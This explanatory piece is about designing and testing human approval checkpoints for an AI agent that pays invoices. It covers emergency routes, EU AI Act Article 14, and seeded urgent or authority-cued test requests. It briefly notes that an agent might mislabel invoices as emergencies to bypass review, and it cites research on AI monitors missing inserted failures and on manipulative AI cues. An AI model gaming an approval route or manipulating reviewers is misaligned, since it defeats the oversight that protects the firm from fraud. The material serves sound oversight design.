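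An emergency route can allow quick action if it gives people less power than the normal route. At the manufacturing firm, it might let one manager freeze outgoing payments or pay a limited sum to an account the firm has used before, but it would not let anyone add a new account. If the invoice really is due at 5 pm, the manager can pay the supplier's old account. If the supplier has closed that account, the payment will probably come back and the firm may owe a late fee, but the money won't go to a stranger.

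These powers should also expire. For accounts that administer computer systems, the FBI recommends granting access for a set time and switching it off when nobody needs it. The same approach would suit an emergency approver.

Someone who did not use the route should then review every use by the next working day and check whether the emergency was real. People acting in an emergency can't be relied on to notice their own mistakes. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* (Appelbaum, Clarke and colleagues, 2019), 15 hospital teams treated a simulated child in an emergency. Errors reached the patient in 52 of 180 doses, and staff noticed only two of them afterwards. Prescribing caused 8 of the errors and preparing or giving the medicine caused 40, so the firm's reviewer should check what the agent did as well as what the manager approved.

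Emergency data requests show how such a route can fail. They had a real purpose, but they let the sender obtain data without the usual verification. TechSpot describes hackers exploiting this fast track by using the names of real officers at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office. A later review might have uncovered the fraud, but it couldn't have made the data private again, so limited powers and reversible steps matter more than the review.

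Even a limited route can be abused. A false alarm could lead a manager to freeze payments to an honest supplier, which may do harm even though the firm can reverse it. Staff with late invoices may start using the route to avoid the queue, and an agent told to get invoices paid promptly may start calling them emergencies. So only a person should be able to open the route, and the firm should cap the total that can pass through it and track how often people use it. If the route handles several payments a week, either the normal review is too slow or people are misusing the route.

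### What Article 14 requires

European law already describes some of what a reviewer needs, although the duties do not yet apply. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers only high-risk AI systems. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. The people in charge must be able to

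- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor its operation
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

Article 14 requires a second reviewer in only one area. Before an organisation acts on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must verify it separately. EU or national law can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. "Separately" suggests something closer to an independent check than a second signature, but the article doesn't specify what each person should see. It also sets no waiting time or minimum catch rate.

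These duties were due to apply to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III on 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amendment that took effect in July moved that date to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. An agent that pays invoices is probably not high-risk under the Act, so Article 14 is likely to be a useful checklist for the manufacturing firm rather than an obligation.

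*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) identifies a mismatch in how the law divides responsibility. The provider that builds a system must make reviewers aware of automation bias, but some causes of the bias lie in the organisation that uses the system and decides how people work. That organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence. A software vendor could therefore warn the clerk about automation bias while the clerk's employer sets a workload that leaves no time to check anything.

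## Testing whether a checkpoint withstands urgent requests

To find out how often its own clerk would refuse a bad payment that comes with a false deadline, a firm can send the clerk harmless test requests, some urgent and some calm, and compare the decisions. It can't learn this from other people's experiments.

### What published experiments have tested

No published experiment appears to have tested whether urgency or authority cues affect people's decisions to approve or refuse an AI agent's actions. Yan gave every group the same descriptions of the actions, and neither Hossain and colleagues nor Anthropic tested urgent wording. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) included urgency and authority claims, but the approvers were language models.

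Apollo Research has inserted failures into real agent activity to see what AI monitors from Anthropic and OpenAI miss. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Apollo's Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) write that nobody has run, or at least publicly shared, a comparable test of the people who review what such monitors flag. They propose measuring how often people override deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents.

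*When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment on people. Each of 120 participants did 12 tasks with AI responses that were either neutral or contained a manipulative cue. On an index of "behavioral vulnerability" from 0 to 1, participants averaged 0.22 with neutral responses, 0.53 with emotional urgency and 0.58 with authority cues.

Those differences are large, but they don't give a firm a catch rate to plan with. The index combines compliance with trust and emotion, so someone who felt alarmed and still decided well could score higher. The urgent responses also mixed time pressure with scarcity and fear. The paper gives the correlation between manipulation strength and the index as 0.71 in one place and 0.90 in another.

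### Writing the matched requests

Each test starts from a scenario, such as a regular supplier's $48,000 invoice. The firm writes a bad request to pay an account missing from the supplier's record and a sound request to pay the account on file. It then words each request in four ways.

| | No authority cue | Authority cue |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | "Payment for invoice 2209." | "Payment for invoice 2209. The finance director has agreed." |
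| Urgent | "Payment for invoice 2209, due by 5 pm today." | "Payment for invoice 2209, due by 5 pm today. The finance director has agreed." |

This produces eight versions of one scenario, in which the amount, the layout and the agent's reasons stay the same. A tester can easily change something else by accident, as Kim did when the first urgent wording also told agents to postpone checks. A neutral phrase of similar length, such as the invoice date, can take the place of an omitted cue.

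Both the sound and the bad versions should have a false deadline. Refusing a sound payment counts as a false refusal even if its deadline is false. The firm should score the clerk's final decision, after any phone call, and record the delay separately. Otherwise a clerk who pauses to confirm a sound payment would look like one who wrongly refused it.

Tests of staff often leave out legitimate requests, but *Employee risk recognition and reporting of malicious elicitations* shows that a workplace can include them. Researchers at MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, tracked whether 72 employees reported harmless networking messages as well as malicious ones. This let them check whether training had improved the employees' judgement or just made them report more messages of both kinds.

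Software should randomly assign each reviewer a version, using each version equally often. No reviewer should see two versions of the same scenario, because the second would reveal the test. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype* describes a similar arrangement for email. Each participant received 60 simulated phishing emails from a larger pool over 30 days, one each morning and one later in the day. The emails used a range of persuasion tactics, including authority and scarcity.

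### Placing the tests among ordinary work

A seeded test should arrive through the same queue as real requests, with matching records in case the clerk checks them. Before the first test, someone should confirm that the software will stop the payment whatever the clerk decides.

The clerk may also ring the supplier or the finance director, who could give the test away or start a real fraud investigation. The Houston Forensic Science Center, a laboratory that secretly tests its own analysts, faced the same problem. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, explain that several police officers let the laboratory submit invented cases in their names. It tells the officer about each case, so that the officer doesn't reveal the test if an analyst calls. The firm would need the same agreement from its finance director and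 a few suppliers.

A quality team separate from the analysts' sections prepares Houston's tests, and by 2018 it was aiming for 5% of each section's monthly casework. At that rate, an accounts department with 1,000 requests a month would get 50 tests, 25 of them bad. At $3 per review, the clerks' time would cost about $150 a month. Preparing the tests costs more. Hundl and colleagues suggest that a programme like Houston's, with about 70 cases a month, needs at least two full-time staff. Test payment requests should take less work to prepare because they don't need physical evidence, such as a crowbar with fingerprints on it.

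### How many requests the test needs

Suppose the firm wants to detect a fall in the catch rate from 80% with calm wording to 60% with urgent wording. The usual formula for the number of bad requests in each condition is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. With rates of 0.8 and 0.6, n is about 82.

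The formula assumes that decisions are independent, but decisions by the same reviewer tend to be similar. If each reviewer judges eight bad requests and any two of their decisions have a correlation of 0.2, the firm has to multiply the sample size by 1 + 7 × 0.2 = 2.4, which brings it to about 197 decisions per condition, or 25 reviewers.

Few accounts departments have 50 reviewers to divide between two conditions, but a smaller department can give each reviewer four calm and four urgent bad requests. Lasting differences between reviewers then cancel out, and the multiplier becomes 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The test needs about 66 decisions per condition, which 17 reviewers could supply.

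| Change to detect | Arrangement | Requests per condition |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate falls from 80% to 60% | Independent decisions | 82 bad |
| Catch rate falls from 80% to 60% | Eight per reviewer, all calm or all urgent | 197 bad |
| Catch rate falls from 80% to 60% | Four calm and four urgent per reviewer | 66 bad |
| False refusal rate rises from 10% to 20% | Independent decisions | 199 sound |
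| Catch rate falls from 80% to 77% | Independent decisions | About 2,900 bad |

Giving every reviewer both wordings saves less if urgency makes some reviewers hurry and others suspicious. An urgent request may also affect how reviewers handle the calm one after it, just as people in the alien-medicine puzzles stayed quick after the timers disappeared. Spacing the tests days apart should help, and at 25 bad test requests a month, the 132 decisions would take more than five months anyway.

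Testing urgency and authority in every combination requires no extra requests if the firm wants only the average effect of each cue, because half of all the requests are urgent and half invoke the director. But finding out whether the two cues together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects takes about four times as many requests for an effect of the same size.

The last row of the table shows that urgent wording changed the response to the hospital's phishing emails by only about three points, which is too small an effect for an ordinary accounts department to detect. If a firm runs 66 bad requests per condition and finds no significant difference, it can reasonably doubt that urgency has a very large effect on its reviewers, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

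Tests also lose participants. In *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention*, researchers randomly assigned about 830 hospital staff to receive one of two questionnaires, but only 82 completed theirs. A firm that asks reviewers to volunteer should base its expected sample size on how many are likely to agree, rather than on how many it employs.

A small firm may prefer a simpler test that sends only urgent bad requests and counts the misses. Zero misses in 30 independent tests would be encouraging, but the true miss rate could still be about 10%, because a reviewer who misses 10% of bad requests has a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of catching 30 in a row. In general, dividing 3 by the number of tests without a miss gives roughly the highest miss rate still plausible, so showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 such tests.

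### Reading the results

The table shows four results the firm might get, each going from calm to urgent wording. The figures are invented.

| Catch rate | False refusal rate | d' | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% → 60% | 10% → 10% | 2.12 → 1.53 | Reviewers skip a check that only bad requests fail |
| 80% → 60% | 10% → 3% | 2.12 → 2.13 | Reviewers are readier to approve everything |
| 80% → 80% | 10% → 20% | 2.12 → 1.68 | Urgency makes reviewers suspicious of sound requests |
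| 5% → 5% | 4% → 4% | 0.11 → 0.11 | Reviewers are not reading the requests |

When the catch rate falls and false refusals stay the same, the clerk has probably stopped comparing the account with the supplier's record. Legitimate requests pass that comparison, so skipping it doesn't change how often the clerk refuses them. Disabling the approve button until the clerk has made the comparison would address this.

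If false refusals also fall, reviewers may be noticing the new account but giving the deadline more weight, so the firm should check whether reviewers feel free to refuse.

A small test can't reliably distinguish these two results. With 82 sound requests per condition and a false refusal rate of about 10%, the margin of error on the difference is roughly nine points either way, so a drop from 10% to 3% could be due to chance. The firm needs about 200 sound requests per condition to distinguish the two results, so it should seed more sound requests than bad ones.

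In the last row, urgency makes no difference only because reviewers hardly respond to the content. To confirm this, the firm can add a few calm requests with a blatant error, such as a $480,000 payment for a $48,000 invoice. A reviewer who approves those is probably not reading, so the urgency result is weak evidence of how they would respond to a deadline they had read.

### What logs can add

Most approval software can record how long a decision took, which evidence the reviewer opened and when they refused a request, but none of these records proves that the reviewer was attentive.

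Decision time is easy to misread. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) describes 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. They approved more of it as they gained experience, yet their median review time rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. The increase may reflect a longer backlog rather than greater care. A firm should measure from when the clerk opens the request, though even that time may include interruptions, such as an unrelated phone call.

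Opening the supplier's record doesn't show that the clerk compared the account numbers, and a clerk who knows the number by heart can check it without opening the record. A late-afternoon drop in refusals is also ambiguous, because it could mean that reviewers are tired or that riskier invoices arrive in the morning. Sending seeded tests at random times helps separate those explanations.

Logs are better at showing that a check did not happen than that it did. If a clerk approves a payment to a new account after two seconds, nobody compared the account details with anything. The firm can also use its seeded tests to learn which records are informative. If clerks spent as long on the bad requests they missed as on those they caught, time spent is a poor measure of attention in that department.

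Asking reviewers how worried they are won't show whether a checkpoint withstands urgent requests, because in the survey by Wu and colleagues, respondents who were more concerned were not consistently more careful about approvals.

### When reviewers recognise a test

Airports have used seeded tests for years. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the security officer spots it. Under EU rules, officers at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

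The tests work only if they look real. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 officers rate 600 X-ray images with projected threats from a European airport. After correction for sampling, 34% of the images contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images of loose items in trays but only 8% of those of bags. Officers at that airport caught 88% of projected threats, and the researchers think such figures probably overstate how many real threats officers would catch. They still consider the scores useful for comparing officers, because those who do better on projected images also do better on a certification test.

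If reviewers recognise some of the tests and refuse them, the checkpoint looks stronger than it is, and urgency also appears to matter less. Suppose the true catch rates are 80% for calm requests and 60% for urgent ones, but reviewers recognise a third of each kind of test and refuse all of those. The measured rates would be about 87% and 73%, so the measured effect of urgency would be 13 points instead of 20.

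Analysts at Houston recognised 51 of the 901 test cases they completed between 2015 and 2018. Clues included handwriting too neat for a police officer, kits with consecutive case numbers, and a record showing that the quality team had handled the evidence. One examiner correctly suspected that a gun was part of a test because it "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it before. The laboratory gives analysts a gift card for identifying a test and charges them $1 for a wrong guess. It uses their reasons to improve later tests, but Hundl and colleagues say the reward made analysts hyperaware of the programme.

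The laboratory rated all 901 results satisfactory. About 810 remain after excluding the recognised cases and 40 firearms checks that examiners knew were tests. If those cases were independent, the rule of three would put the rate of unsatisfactory results below about 0.4%. But the laboratory rated one case satisfactory even though a supervisor and an analyst had both missed a ticked box asking for fingerprint work.

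Announcing each test would avoid deception, but it would only measure how reviewers behave when they know they are being tested. *Blind testing in firearms* warns that analysts behave differently in open tests, which may inflate their accuracy. The payment tests therefore need ordinary suppliers, amounts and invoice numbers. If urgent wording appears only in tests, reviewers will learn to recognize tests by it, which is another reason to include it in sound requests.

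### When the tests differ from real cases

A test can be too easy even when nobody recognises it as a test. The best models for test requests are frauds the firm has suffered or narrowly avoided. Phishing emails offer a rough guide to wording. In *Peering into the Phish Bowl*, Neil, Dawkins and colleagues analysed 59 real phishing emails and found a sense of urgency in 47% and a sender posing as a friend, colleague, supervisor or authority figure in 86%. Somebody had spotted all of these emails, so the sample may miss subtler ones. The best way to measure the effect of each cue, such as urgency, is to include it in half the test requests. To estimate the catch rate in real work, the firm should then weight the results by how often each cue appears in real cases.

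How often bad requests appear also matters. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people miss more targets, and raise fewer false alarms, when targets are rare. If 10 of 1,000 real requests are bad and the firm adds 25 bad and 25 sound test requests, the share of bad requests rises from 1% to 3.3%. Reviewers who notice the increase may become more alert, so the catch rate measured during testing might drop once the tests stop.

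Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found such an effect with students who searched for rare letters on a screen. In one experiment, adding test trials raised the share of ordinary targets they found from 68.0% to 75.6% without a significant change in false alarms. But in another, students got no better at finding a letter that never appeared in the tests. Similarly, a firm that tests its clerks only with new bank accounts may make them better at spotting those but not duplicate invoices.

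More tests may also just make people more willing to say something is wrong. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared inserted tests with having two people search each image for simulated tumours. The tests increased both correct detections and false alarms, with no convincing gain in people's ability to tell images with tumours from those without. Inserting legitimate requests as well would show a firm whether its staff are getting better at spotting bad requests or just objecting more often.

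### Testing staff without losing their trust

Tests like these deceive people at work, and a badly chosen one can do lasting damage. *What Makes Phishing Simulation Campaigns (Un)Acceptable?*, by Schwab, Nussbaum and colleagues, describes how Tribune Publishing sent staff fake emails promising bonuses of $5,000 to $10,000 after years of layoffs and pay cuts. The emails caused public outrage and a loss of trust.

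Schwab and colleagues also asked 793 people to judge a planned phishing simulation. People found it more acceptable if employees had consented beforehand, and less acceptable if clicking led to an interview or dismissal. Neither factor significantly changed whether people said they would deliberately click to disrupt the test. The company was imaginary, and people might feel differently about a real test that had fooled them.

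The firm can get reviewers' consent without spoiling the test. It can tell them that it will send test requests over the next six months, explain what it will do with the results and let them object, without saying which requests are tests. The warning will probably make reviewers somewhat more careful, so the firm should treat the catch rate as an upper estimate. When someone refuses a test request, the firm should immediately tell them it was a test so they don't waste time investigating a nonexistent fraud.

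There are both fairness and statistical reasons not to punish individuals for their results. A reviewer who catches six of eight bad requests has a measured catch rate of 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 97%, so the reviewer could be one of the best in the department or one of the worst. Airports can set minimum scores because officers see projected threats all the time, whereas a clerk might see one or two bad test requests a month. Until a clerk has judged many more, the firm should use the results to change the checkpoint and offer help to anyone who seems to be struggling.

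Reviewers may also start to assume that any strange request is a test. This does little harm if they refuse the request, but they may not report a real fraud if they think it's a test. The firm should ask for the same report whether reviewers suspect a test or a fraud, and have the test team reply quickly when a request isn't one of theirs.
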